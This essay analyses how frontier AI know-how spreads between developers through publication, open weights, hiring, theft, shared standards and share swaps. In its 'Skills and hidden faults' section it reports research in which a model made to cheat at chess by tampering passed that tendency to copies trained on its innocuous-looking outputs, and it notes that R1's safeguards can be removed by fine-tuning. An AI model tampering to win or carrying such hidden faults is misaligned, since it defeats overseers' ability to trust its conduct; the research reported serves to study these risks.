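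Sequoia Capital leaves open who should qualify for a licence, what it should cost, and how far access should lag behind the frontier. A rule on that lag would set a minimum leak delay. If developers could distil a model only six months after its release, a follower that relied on licences and took three months to train would be 10.5 points behind at the usual rate of progress. At the 1.9-fold speed-up that METR estimated for Anthropic, it would be 20 points behind. To keep the gap at 10.5 points, the wait would have to be cut from six months to less than two.

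## Publication, open weights, staff moves and theft

A company can keep rivals from training on its newest model by not selling it, but they can still learn from its published research, models anyone can download, former employees and stolen files. Publication and open weights help followers in much the same way as leaks, though they aren't strictly leaks, and a developer that wants to protect its lead can stop publishing research and releasing weights.

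### How GPT-3 spread

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, then the leading language model, in May 2020. Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022) traced how similar models spread, using case studies of nine models and the views of about thirty experts. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. Researchers outside the big companies waited 23 months to download a model as good as GPT-3. That model was OPT-175B, which Meta built as a deliberate copy of GPT-3 and shared with approved researchers in May 2022.

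DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and chips to build something like GPT-3. Cottier thought they had lacked only an understanding of how useful such models are and how predictably they improve with size. They gained it from GPT-3, and the rest of what OpenAI published made little difference to them.

Published details mattered more to Meta and to EleutherAI, an independent research group that tried to copy GPT-3 but produced a smaller model. Cottier estimated some of the effects.

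| What was public or missing | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| GPT-3's training settings were public | Saved EleutherAI one month |
| No public training code | Cost EleutherAI two months and Meta two weeks |
| No ready-made dataset or code to prepare one | Cost EleutherAI four weeks |

These effects are small compared with a lag of 23 months. The main obstacle was the cost of computing, followed by a shortage of people who knew how to train large models. Meta's final training run cost about $1.7 million, compared with $12 million for GPT-3, mostly because chips had improved in the meantime. All these figures are rough, and Cottier warned that many of the ranges span a factor of ten.

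Cottier also estimated that if OpenAI had published nothing, another developer would probably have made the same discovery about six months later, with a 90 percent range of 1 to 18 months. OpenAI held its paper back for about four months, and DeepMind held back its Gopher paper for about nine. Cottier thought both delays slowed the spread significantly, and he gave a 70 percent chance that the top developers would publish less in future. In a companion post, *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, he cautioned that later models might spread in other ways. His study left out staff leaks and espionage because neither seemed to have mattered yet.

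### From o1 to R1

Reasoning models spread much faster than GPT-3 had, although OpenAI published far less about them. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced o1 on 12 September 2024. It reported that OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to work through a problem before answering, and that the model's results kept improving with more training and more time to think. o1 solved 74 percent of the problems on the AIME mathematics contest, compared with 12 percent for OpenAI's previous model. The post did not describe the training in enough detail to reproduce it, and OpenAI hid the model's raw reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

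In *o1 a technical primer*, Jesse Hoogland wrote that OpenAI had "leaked enough bits to tightly constrain the space of possibilities" for how o1 worked. He inferred that the training and data were new, but not the model's architecture. OpenAI's Noam Brown had said that nobody programmed in the model's problem-solving habits, which ruled out any method that relied on hand-coding them.

DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model on 20 November, 69 days after o1. DeepSeek said the model matched OpenAI's preview on two mathematics tests, and The Decoder's *First open source alternative to OpenAI's o1 comes from China* noted that users could watch it reason. Other groups were also trying to reproduce o1. *Imitate, Explore, and Self-Improve*, a reproduction report from December 2024, lists at least four other projects with "o1" in their names. It also thanks DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team for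 opening their reasoning systems to the public, so followers were already learning from one another.

The finished R1 came out in January 2025, 130 days after o1's preview. Mercer, Spillard and Martin (2025), in *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI*, judged it competitive with OpenAI's models at a fraction of the cost. The method was fairly simple. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, report that reinforcement learning alone, with no examples of reasoning to imitate, raised an early version's score on AIME from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. DeepSeek then trained the model further to make its output readable and more useful for other work.

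Knowing that a method works can save a developer a lot of time, even without the details. Suppose there are ten plausible ways to make a model reason, only one of them works, and each takes two months to test. A developer that tries them one at a time will need eleven months on average, while a rival that knows which one worked needs two. A developer with enough chips to test all ten at once would also need only two months, so knowing which one worked would save it computing power instead of time.

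This makes know-how and progress information hard to separate. OpenAI's announcement was mostly about how far it had got, but rivals also learned from it how to use their chips. It's also very hard to sell a product while hiding that it works.

The speed of DeepSeek's response has other possible explanations. Sixty-nine days is a short time to start from nothing, and DeepSeek had published the reinforcement learning algorithm behind R1 in February 2024, seven months before o1. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* cites media reports that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of distillation. Most likely, DeepSeek was already working on something similar, and o1 gave it a good reason to put in much more effort. Nobody outside the company can tell how much each factor contributed.

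R1 then spread quickly. DeepSeek released the model's weights and described the method, but withheld some implementation details. According to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), other researchers still reached comparable performance with similar training and fully open data. The AI researcher Huan Sun told Scientific American that almost all reinforcement learning on language models in 2025 might have drawn on R1 in some way. OpenAI responded in February 2025 by showing users a more detailed version of its newest model's reasoning, according to TechTalks' *OpenAI reveals o3’s reasoning process to bridge gap with DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

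### Whether companies now publish less

Google DeepMind tightened its rules on publication in early 2025. Seven current and former staff told the Financial Times that vetting had become stricter, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a passage from the newspaper's story that mentions a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. One researcher said they couldn't imagine the company now giving away the transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, which Google published in 2017.

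OpenAI held back its GPT-3 paper, and DeepMind its Gopher paper, for about six months, so embargoes of that length aren't new. But they set followers back further as research speeds up. During a six-month embargo, the frontier moves 7 index points at the usual rate and about 13 at the rate METR estimated for Anthropic.

Counts of papers suggest the same thing, though less clearly. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) found that the share of papers with a company author at five AI conferences had dropped by 2024 from its peak between 2018 and 2021. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that the share of industry-funded papers has fallen 14 percent since 2020. The remaining company papers document their methods better than before. One explanation in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* is that companies now publish mainly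 what no longer gives them an edge. If so, the counts understate how much useful information followers have lost.

许 (2026), in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* ("Over half of AI start-ups have never published a research paper"), describes a study of 317 private AI companies that had each reached a value of over $1 billion. More than half had never led a scientific paper, and only eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had led five or more. But the study's leader, John Ioannidis of Stanford, counted only journal articles, conference papers and preprints. He left out the blog posts and technical reports in which AI companies often announce their work, so he would not have counted OpenAI's post on o1.

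Xu also quotes two researchers on why AI companies have little reason to publish. Nur Ahmed says a drug company can publish a discovery and still protect it with a patent, while an AI company usually gains little from disclosure. Mohamed Abdalla cites the transformer, which Google partly patented but nobody paid to use.

A broader measure of openness has also fallen. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave developers an average of 40 points out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, and found them especially secretive about training data and computing power. New criteria and newly included companies may explain part of the fall, but Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* singles out Meta, whose score fell from 60 to 31. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant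 control over what outside testers of their models publish because they were worried about trade secrets.

The leading companies probably publish less of what a rival could use, while DeepSeek published a good deal. That combination could widen the gap, because a leader that reads its followers' papers and releases few of its own learns more from them than they learn from it.

### Open weights

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models, to approved researchers. About a week later somebody leaked them online. In Meta's tests, a LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters did better on most benchmarks than GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Hobbyists were soon running small versions on laptops, and in March a team at Stanford announced that it had trained one to follow instructions for less than $600.

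The leak did not reduce OpenAI's lead, since Meta was behind and GPT-4 came out the same month. It did help people who could never have trained such a model. In July Meta released the next version, Llama 2, which anyone could download and most companies could use commercially. According to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek also released open-weight models, and Google and OpenAI eventually published some alongside the ones they sell.

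Weights don't show how the developer made them, but they spare the user most of the cost. Cottier estimated that in 2022 it cost $240 to generate 150 million words in a day with BLOOM, an open model about the size of GPT-3, and that one very good computer science graduate could have set it up within three months. But he was 85 percent confident that every publicly known model of this kind had been built by, or together with, a company that specialised in machine learning and had over $10 million.

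Developers in the United States and China now build on each other's open models, as Hsiao reported. *Evaluating the effectiveness of open-weight LLMs for multi-domain Bengali text classification* reports that one of the small models DeepSeek released with R1 combines Meta's Llama 3.1 with reasoning learned from R1. In November 2026 the American coding company Cognition announced SWE-2.1, which it built by applying its own reinforcement learning to an open-weight model from Moonshot, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Models & labs*.

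A company that builds on an open-weights model gets strong general ability for free and can spend its money on one skill, but it also inherits the original developer's lag. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at release, so a company that then spent two months training it further would release a model about four months behind in general ability, though it might be ahead in its own specialty.

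Open weights therefore make developers in the middle much more equal but barely affect the leader's position. Careless users can also get them as easily as careful ones, and nobody can recall the weights once they are released. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that users could weaken R1's built-in safeguards by training it further.

### Staff moves

People who have trained large models know things that aren't in any paper, such as which experiments failed and what a training run looks like just before it goes wrong. A developer trying to catch up may not need many such people. Cottier estimated that about four people with two years' relevant experience between them could have copied GPT-3 in 2022 with $10 million for computing, but that doing it with $2 million would have taken talent and hardware that only the top three to seven developers had.

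In the summer of 2025, Meta set up a new AI laboratory and hired researchers on a large scale from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), an interview with OpenAI's research chief Mark Chen, covers the "constant recruiting raids" on his laboratory of about 500 people.

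In August 2026, a year after the hiring, Meta was still about six months behind OpenAI on Epoch AI's index. It might have been much further behind without its recruits, but what they knew about OpenAI's methods was by then a year old. A developer that learns a rival's methods by hiring its staff has to keep hiring them to stay current, and faster research means each recruit's knowledge goes out of date sooner.

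A rival that hires away the leader's staff may narrow the gap both by speeding up its own work and by slowing the leader's. Publishing a paper doesn't slow the leader in this way. But the leader can recruit too, and if it has the most money and the best chips, the strongest researchers may prefer to work there.

American courts have so far done fairly little to stop information from spreading through staff moves. Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, accusing it of poaching employees to obtain source code and other secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026, writing that xAI had identified no misconduct by OpenAI and had pointed instead to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time (order quoted in Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code*, 2026). xAI then filed another complaint, centred on one former engineer,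 Xuechen Li.

Lin dismissed that version in June and barred xAI from amending it. According to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything confidential, or that its engineers knew he might have done so. Lin reasoned that asking a new hire about past work isn't the same as encouraging theft, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

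The ruling leaves open whether any secrets reached OpenAI, but it makes it hard to sue a rival merely for hiring people and talking to them. The individual employee runs a greater risk. xAI brought a separate case against Li, and Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler Quoted in Ars Technica Article About xAI v. OpenAI Lawsuit* describes an FBI investigation alongside it.

Employers can also try to stop people from joining a competitor by having them sign non-compete agreements. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, has refused to enforce most of these agreements since the nineteenth century. Michigan also refused until 1985, when it lifted its ban, apparently by accident. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming used the change as a natural experiment in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (2009). Job changes among Michigan inventors fell by about 8 percent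 relative to other states that did not enforce non-competes, and by more among inventors with narrow specialties.

Fewer job changes should mean less shared knowledge. Almeida and Kogut (1999), in *Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks*, tracked patent citations and careers in the semiconductor industry and found that engineers who changed firms carried knowledge to other firms nearby, especially in Silicon Valley. An 8 percent fall in job changes is modest, though, and AI researchers have few potential employers that aren't competitors. In Britain, Google DeepMind reportedly holds some staff to noncompete agreements of up to a year, which could add up to twelve months to the leak delay for the knowledge they carry.

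### Theft

The best-documented theft from an AI company is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. According to the trial evidence summarised in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* (2026), Ding took more than two thousand pages about the chips, networks and software that let Google's data centres train large models, between May 2022 and April 2023. Meanwhile he was discussing a senior job at one Chinese start-up and founding another, and he told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He left Google in December 2023, and prosecutors charged him in March 2024, almost two years after the thefts began.

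A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because he found too little evidence that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*).

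In September the judge sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). He is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

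Ding's theft probably didn't narrow any gap. He took designs for a data centre, and a follower with those designs would still have had to make or buy the chips, much as the Soviet Union had to make plutonium. But court cases involve only thieves who were caught, and a state that stole successfully would keep quiet, so known cases can't show how much theft there is.

Stolen weights would be far more useful than stolen designs. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo and colleagues, 2024) concluded that AI companies could not yet protect their weights from the most capable states, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic strengthened its defences in May 2025 to stop criminals and most other attackers, but not sophisticated state attackers. Companies have good reasons to reveal little about their current security, so outsiders can't easily judge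 how much has changed.

Research secrets may be even harder to protect than weights. A company can keep the weights of an unreleased model on a limited number of closely watched machines, but researchers have to discuss their work with one another. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, reports that friendly security testers gained access to Anthropic's internal messaging system in October 2026. An intruder might learn which methods had worked, and the history of o1 suggests that this knowledge alone can save a competitor months.

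### How the channels differ

| Channel | What passes | Who gains first | Main source of delay | If the leader becomes secretive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Methods, and news that they work | Everyone, including the leader | Vetting and embargoes | Stops |
| Open weights | A finished model | Anyone with the chips to run it | The publisher's own lag | Continues if other developers still publish |
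| Staff moves | Ideas and unwritten skill | The new employer | The wait until somebody leaves | Continues |
| Theft | Documents, code, possibly weights | The thief or a sponsor | Varies, and often stays hidden | Continues if security fails |

Publication and open weights help the whole field, and the weakest developers probably benefit most from a free model. Hiring and theft favour organisations that are already strong, because attracting researchers takes money and using stolen information takes skill and computing power. If information spread mainly through hiring and theft, a few large rivals might stay close to the leader while everybody else fell behind.

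These channels also interact. Thousands of researchers could build on DeepSeek's weights and paper, but a company that wanted to repeat the work at full scale still needed people who could run the training. Cottier called one form of this interaction a diffusion cascade, in which published datasets, tools and smaller models make it easier to build a large model that nobody has published. A leader can therefore lose part of its advantage without releasing anything, because others publish work that helps rivals build a similar model.

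If the leader stops publishing and keeps its best model to itself, rivals may not learn that a new method works. Open weights from other companies can only bring followers up to those companies' level. The leader's newest discoveries would then spread mainly through staff moves and theft. If the leader has 500 researchers, rivals will always find someone to hire, but if AI did most of the research, as Bostrom imagined, very few people might know enough to be worth hiring. Theft would then matter more, and it would help whichever rival was best at stealing, regardless of how careful that rival was with what it stole.

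## Shared standards and whether knowledge passes between different AI systems

A leader's method or file is of little use to a rival unless it works in the rival's own system. Hanson expected that it usually would, because developers would share standards. Yudkowsky doubted this, which was one of his main reasons for expecting a single AI to pull ahead of the rest.

### Why improvements might stay where they are made

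In "Permitted Possibilities and Locality" (3 December 2008; chapter 37 of Hanson and Yudkowsky), Yudkowsky argued against a view he attributed to Hanson, in which many specialised AIs trade knowledge and skills and the whole economy improves together. He pointed out that no such trade existed in the AI of the time. Developers shared examples, such as databases of past chess games, but each program did its own learning, and nobody sold a finished understanding of chess to plug into a new program.

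He thought this was because learned content makes sense only inside the system that learned it. Suppose two AIs run identical code and both see an apple for the first time. Each forms its own concept of the apple and builds further ideas on it, and by then their thoughts are "effectively written in a different language". They could start to build a common language from the apple they both saw, but that takes work. If the AIs also have different designs, it takes so much work that relearning everything from the raw data is easier, and cheaper computing makes relearning easier still.

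Improvements to an AI's code are also hard to pass between different systems. An AI can change its own program much more easily than it can sell the change to an AI that runs on a different one. An AI that improves itself therefore keeps the improvement to itself and uses it to find the next one.

Yudkowsky allowed two exceptions. AIs with the same design might trade learned content if somebody built them to do so. Very sophisticated AIs might also trade general insights, such as a new algorithm, because they would understand what it was for and could rebuild it. But an AI that could do this could also do AI research, and he didn't expect many such AIs to exist before one had taken off. Even if AIs traded, he compared humans to a country that can't adopt any new technology, because nobody can install an improvement in a human brain.

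### Hanson's reply

Hanson replied three days later in "Shared AI Wins" (chapter 44). He wrote that almost every new technology starts in a wide variety of styles and then converges on one that later seems obvious. For example, some cars once ran on steam, and some mail travelled through pneumatic tubes. As people build and use a technology, they learn what works, and they benefit from using what everyone else uses. Developers who stick with odd standards tend to become marginal. Hanson expected visionaries to produce the variety that Yudkowsky had seen at AI conferences, but he thought that commercial developers try much harder to be compatible.

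Hanson also believed that an AI would need an enormous amount of content, which a loner starting from scratch could hardly put together. He admired Cyc, a project whose staff enter common-sense facts into a database by hand. He expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge and translate it into their own formats. He called it "pure fantasy" to think that feeding raw data into the right mathematical design could produce human-level intelligence.

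### Designs converged, but content did not travel as Hanson expected

Hanson was right about design. By 2023, when *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* compared their predictions, most of the field had settled on neural networks, and largely on the transformer. A better transformer would improve speech and image recognition as well as language models. Neither man had bet on neural networks in 2008. In a conversation Yudkowsky recounted that December, someone asks whether he is using them, and he replies "emphatically not".

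The software around the models has converged too. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues at the University of Chicago experimented on language models from Alibaba and Google, which are competitors. They generated text with the free program vLLM and retrained the models with a free library from the company Hugging Face. Twenty years ago, AI systems from two different companies would rarely have had enough in common to be studied with the same tools.

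On content, Yudkowsky described the practice better than Hanson did. No leading developer needed Cyc. They fed a large part of everything people have written into a transformer and let it learn, which is close to what Hanson had called a fantasy. A commenter on the scorecard added that developers mostly retrain their systems without reusing anything, and thought this would be very surprising if Hanson were right. Developers share text, as chess programmers once shared databases of games, but each new model does its own learning.

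The scorecard also credits Hanson on sharing algorithms, but so far people have done most of the sharing. A researcher reads about a rival's method, understands it, and writes a version for another system. This resembles Yudkowsky's exception for sophisticated minds, with humans in that role, so it doesn't refute his claim about AIs that can't do AI research.

AIs are beginning to do AI research themselves. By Anthropic's own rating, Claude led about a quarter of the company's research and development work in August 2026, and OpenAI and Google have models of similar general ability. So several AIs can now do some AI research, and none has taken off within weeks. This is some evidence against Yudkowsky's view, though he could answer that none of them does all of the research yet.

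### Moving the inside of one model into another

An open-weight model lets outsiders work on the learned content directly. The cheapest common way to change such a model is an adapter, a small correction to its parameters. In the usual method, called LoRA, the new parameters are

new weights = original weights + *BA*

where *B* and *A* are two thin tables of numbers that multiply to give a correction as large as the original table. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a typical adapter has 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million, or 0.4 percent as many. Anyone with the same base model can download the adapter and add it in seconds. Added to a different model, it corrects numbers that mean something else.

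Even two models with the same design have this problem. Suppose a tiny network has two internal units. In one copy, the first unit responds to cats and the second to dogs. In another copy, trained from a different random start, the two are swapped. Both copies work equally well, but averaging their parameters gives two units that each respond half to cats and half to dogs, so the combined network can't distinguish cats from dogs.

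Averaging two models can work when both began as the same trained model, because each unit still has roughly its original function. The scorecard cites two retrained versions of one image generator as evidence for Hanson, and a commenter listed similar results for language models. Another commenter replied that the need for a common starting model rules out the vast majority of pairs of large language models. There may also be little demand for such mergers, since most of these models were trained on much the same text and contain much the same knowledge.

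Researchers are working on ways around the barrier. *GRAFT* (2026) notes that established methods for combining adapters assume a shared base model. Trans-LoRA, an earlier method for moving an adapter to a new model, generates artificial examples of the task and trains a new adapter on them, so it transfers training data rather than the adapter itself. *GRAFT* uses the old adapter only as a starting point for more training. *Can Heterogeneous Language Models Be Fused?* (2026) is more optimistic, arguing that different transformer families have partly similar structures. Its method moves corrections only between the parts that match. The common transformer design thus lowers the barrier a little, but moving learned content between models is still much harder than copying a file.

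### A test with hidden preferences

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning, which happens to test Yudkowsky's apple example. In the version that Nief and colleagues describe, the researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time. They ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers and discard any answer that contains anything else. They then train a student model on about 10,000 of these lists and ask it to name its favourite animal. The student often answers "cat" if it started as a copy of the teacher's base model.

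Nobody could learn about cats by reading the numbers. One explanation for the copy's shift towards cats is that whatever makes the word "cat" more likely inside a model also makes certain numbers slightly more likely, so learning to produce those numbers makes the copy favour cats too. In a different model, the same numbers may be tied to something else. The experiment therefore distinguishes between what any reader could learn from the text and what a model can pick up through another model's internal associations.

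Cloud and colleagues found that the preference didn't pass from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to Alibaba's Qwen. Later experiments mostly support this. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested preferences for three animals in both directions between Qwen and OLMo, an American open model, and found no transfer. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained two students on the same million lists written by a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80 percent of its answers, depending on the settings. The other student, based on Meta's Llama, did so in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training.

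Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) made the most careful comparison, in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They used Pythia and OLMo, two families of small research models that include versions with different random starting parameters or different training text. They counted a success when a student model favoured its teacher's preferred animal more than every comparison student did. The comparison students were trained on lists from a teacher without the preference.

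| Teacher and student | Runs that succeeded | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same start, text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different start, text in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different start, same collection of text | 48% | 3.4 points |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

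(The gain is in percentage points of probability that the student names the animal.)

The models in the third row are very similar to the two AIs that run the same code and look at the same apple. They have the same design and read the same text in the same order, and only their random starting parameters differ. That difference removed most of the effect, so Yudkowsky seems to have been right that running the same code isn't enough.

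Tang and colleagues instead emphasise that some transfer occurred under every condition they tried, so models don't strictly need a common starting point. In Pythia, though, the strongest transfers between different models often came after long training that also made the student models worse at language.

Transfer was more reliable when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word instead of its finished text. A preference for bears then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. But this required compatible vocabularies, a shared standard in which both models divide text into many of the same pieces. In a related test, the researchers left animal names out of what the student learned from, and almost nothing passed from a small Pythia model to a larger one. Most of what had passed between models was apparently the teacher's higher probability for words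 such as "bear", which any model with the same vocabulary can use. Rival developers can rarely see these probabilities.

### Skills and hidden faults

A developer trying to catch up wants a rival's skills rather than preferences such as a favourite animal. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether one model could pass another the skill of counting how often a letter appears in a list of words. They trained a Qwen model until it was right 95 percent of the time, then had it answer 11,000 ordinary requests unrelated to counting or spelling. Training a second copy of Qwen on those answers raised its counting accuracy from 27 to 60 percent.

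Training Nemotron, a model from the chip company Nvidia, on answers from a letter-counting Qwen model did not improve its ability to count letters. It scored 9.8 percent before the training and 9.5 percent after. When the researchers instead trained it on letter-counting examples with the correct answers, it reached 81 percent, so it could learn the skill from direct examples but not from traces of the Qwen model's internal workings.

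Distillation works between rivals, even though subliminal learning mostly doesn't, because the text itself contains the skill. Someone who wants a rival model's coding ability collects its solutions to coding problems, and any capable model can learn from them. The difference between model families therefore matters much less than it does in subliminal learning.

Building on a common base model also carries a risk. Dubiński and colleagues made a Qwen model cheat in a chess game that it could win only by tampering, then trained copies of the original model on lists of numbers that the cheating model produced. The copies tried to cheat in 58 percent of games, compared with 11 percent for the original. The copies learned from the cheating model's probabilities, which made the effect stronger. Nief and colleagues found such effects fragile. A model that learned from another model to like wolves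 named them in about 50 percent of its answers when given the instructions used in training, but in only 13 percent with no instructions. Even so, companies that build on the same open model and train on each other's outputs could pass on faults that no inspection of the text would find.

### The Model Context Protocol

Developers have also agreed on how AI systems connect to other software. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 as an open format through which an AI application can use outside tools, such as a company's database or calendar. Without a common format, developers have to write a separate connection for each combination of application and tool, so five applications and 10,000 tools would need 50,000 connections. With a common format, each application and each tool needs to support it only once, for a total of 10,005 implementations.

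Anthropic's competitors adopted its Model Context Protocol (MCP) within a year. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) lists OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft Copilot among the products that use it. It counts over 10,000 active public servers (the programs that make a tool available through MCP) and more than 97 million monthly downloads of the software kits for building with it. Automated systems download the same kit repeatedly, so the number of people involved is much smaller. But Hanson's prediction that commercial developers would converge on common formats held up very well here.

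On 9 December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation. Anthropic co-founded the new foundation with OpenAI and the payments company Block, which each contributed a project too. Anthropic said MCP's maintainers would keep making the technical decisions. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that eight companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had each paid $350,000 for influence over the foundation's strategy, its budget and which new projects it accepts. The Agentic AI Foundation announced 97 more members in 2026. Small developers can use MCP for free, but the leading companies have more say in the foundation's direction.

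The Model Context Protocol (MCP) doesn't transfer knowledge of how to build a model. It makes products more equal because the maker of a weak model no longer has to persuade thousands of companies to support it, but connecting that model to 10,000 tools doesn't change the capability gap between it and stronger models.

A common format such as MCP may even help the leader win customers. A business that has connected its tools through MCP can replace one company's model with another's fairly cheaply. That protects a new developer from being shut out, but it also means that customers can all move to the best model as soon as it appears. Of the items on Hanson's list, a common format weakens network effects and strengthens sensitivity to quality.

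### Whether standards help followers or the leader

Shared standards shorten one part of the leak delay, the time a follower needs to put new information to use. Suppose a method takes two months to leak. A rival with a similar design then needs one more month to use it, and a rival with an unusual design needs four. If the leader gains 14 index points a year and the rivals advance only through leaks, the first rival is 3.5 points behind and the second is 7. But if using the method means training a new model from scratch, a common design doesn't shorten the training run.

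The leading companies all have much the same design and tools, which probably helps explain why several of them could release reasoning models within six months. But Meta and xAI have the same public designs and software, and in August 2026 they still trailed OpenAI by months. The differences between frontier companies must therefore come from things that shared standards don't spread, such as private methods, training environments, or skill in running very large projects.

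The effect is much larger below the frontier. Developers who build on the same open-weight model all start with what it has learned, and they can trade their changes to it. The resulting adapters and merged models circulate within open families such as Qwen and Llama. OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the weights of their best models, so outsiders can't merge anything with them.

Creating a standard hasn't guaranteed a lead. Google published the transformer, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google in language models. Meta created PyTorch, the software most researchers now use to write their models, and later handed it to the Linux Foundation. Both were free to use, and rivals gained as much from them as Google and Meta did.

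A standard that one company controls can make others dependent on that company. Nvidia owns CUDA, the software that lets programmers use its chips for general calculations. The scorecard describes how the program behind the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition relied on CUDA. Since then, researchers have written so much code for it that switching to another company's chips can mean months of extra work. CUDA made it easier for AI developers to share code, but it tied most of them to a single supplier. An AI developer could gain a similar position if most businesses came to depend on a format that only its models supported, so its rivals have good reason to want a foundation to control MCP.

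Yudkowsky's exception for AIs of the same design may help the leader most. Learned content passes most easily between models that began as the same model, and a company that runs thousands of copies of its best system has more such models than anyone else. It can train copies on different tasks, combine what they learn, and install the result in every copy at once, while outsiders get only the answers it chooses to sell. Hanson expected developers with unusual standards to fall behind, and so far they mostly have. But a company far enough ahead might no longer need other developers' improvements, and could then change its design in ways that make its leaked methods harder for others to use.

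## Shares in rivals and agreements to exchange information

Hanson thought that developers worried about losing the race could also agree to swap shares or information. Some AI companies now own large stakes in their competitors, and a few have agreed to exchange information, mostly about safety.

### What a swap of shares changes

Suppose two firms race for a prize of 100 and each owns a fraction *s* of the other. The winner keeps 100(1 − *s*) for its other shareholders, and the loser gets 100*s*. At *s* = 0.2 they get 80 and 20, so the difference between winning and losing falls from 100 to 60.

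After the swap, a rival's success is worth *s*/(1 − *s*) as much as a team's own, so in the race model behind the *D*/*e* formula

enmity = 1 − *s*/(1 − *s*) = (1 − 2*s*)/(1 − *s*)

This assumes that without the swap the loser would get nothing. The last column gives the leader's safety when its lead is 0.3.

| Share each firm owns of the other | Winner gets | Loser gets | Enmity | Leader's safety |
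|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 10% | 90 | 10 | 0.89 | 0.34 |
| 20% | 80 | 20 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| 33% | 67 | 33 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 40% | 60 | 40 | 0.33 | 0.90 |

Small share swaps do little to offset a leak's effect on safety. If a leak halves the lead, each firm would have to own a third of the other to restore the leader's safety to its earlier level, which would bring the two firms close to a merger.

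Shares also divide only the money, so the winner still decides what its AI does and who may use it. If half the value of winning lies in that control, a 20 percent share swap lowers enmity to 0.89 instead of 0.75. A team that thinks its rival has terrible values will mind losing almost as much even if it receives dividends.

Shares in a rival protect a firm's owners if the firm loses the race, but not if a disaster ruins both firms, because their shares in both would then be worthless. A winner powerful enough to ignore the courts could also refuse to pay its shareholders, so this protection is least reliable in the takeover that Yudkowsky feared.

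### Who owns whom

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, reports the main holdings from the final prospectus. At the offer price, Amazon's 14.6 percent is worth about $161 billion and Google's 13.4 percent about $147 billion. Amazon also holds notes that would raise its share to 23.6 percent if it converted them all.

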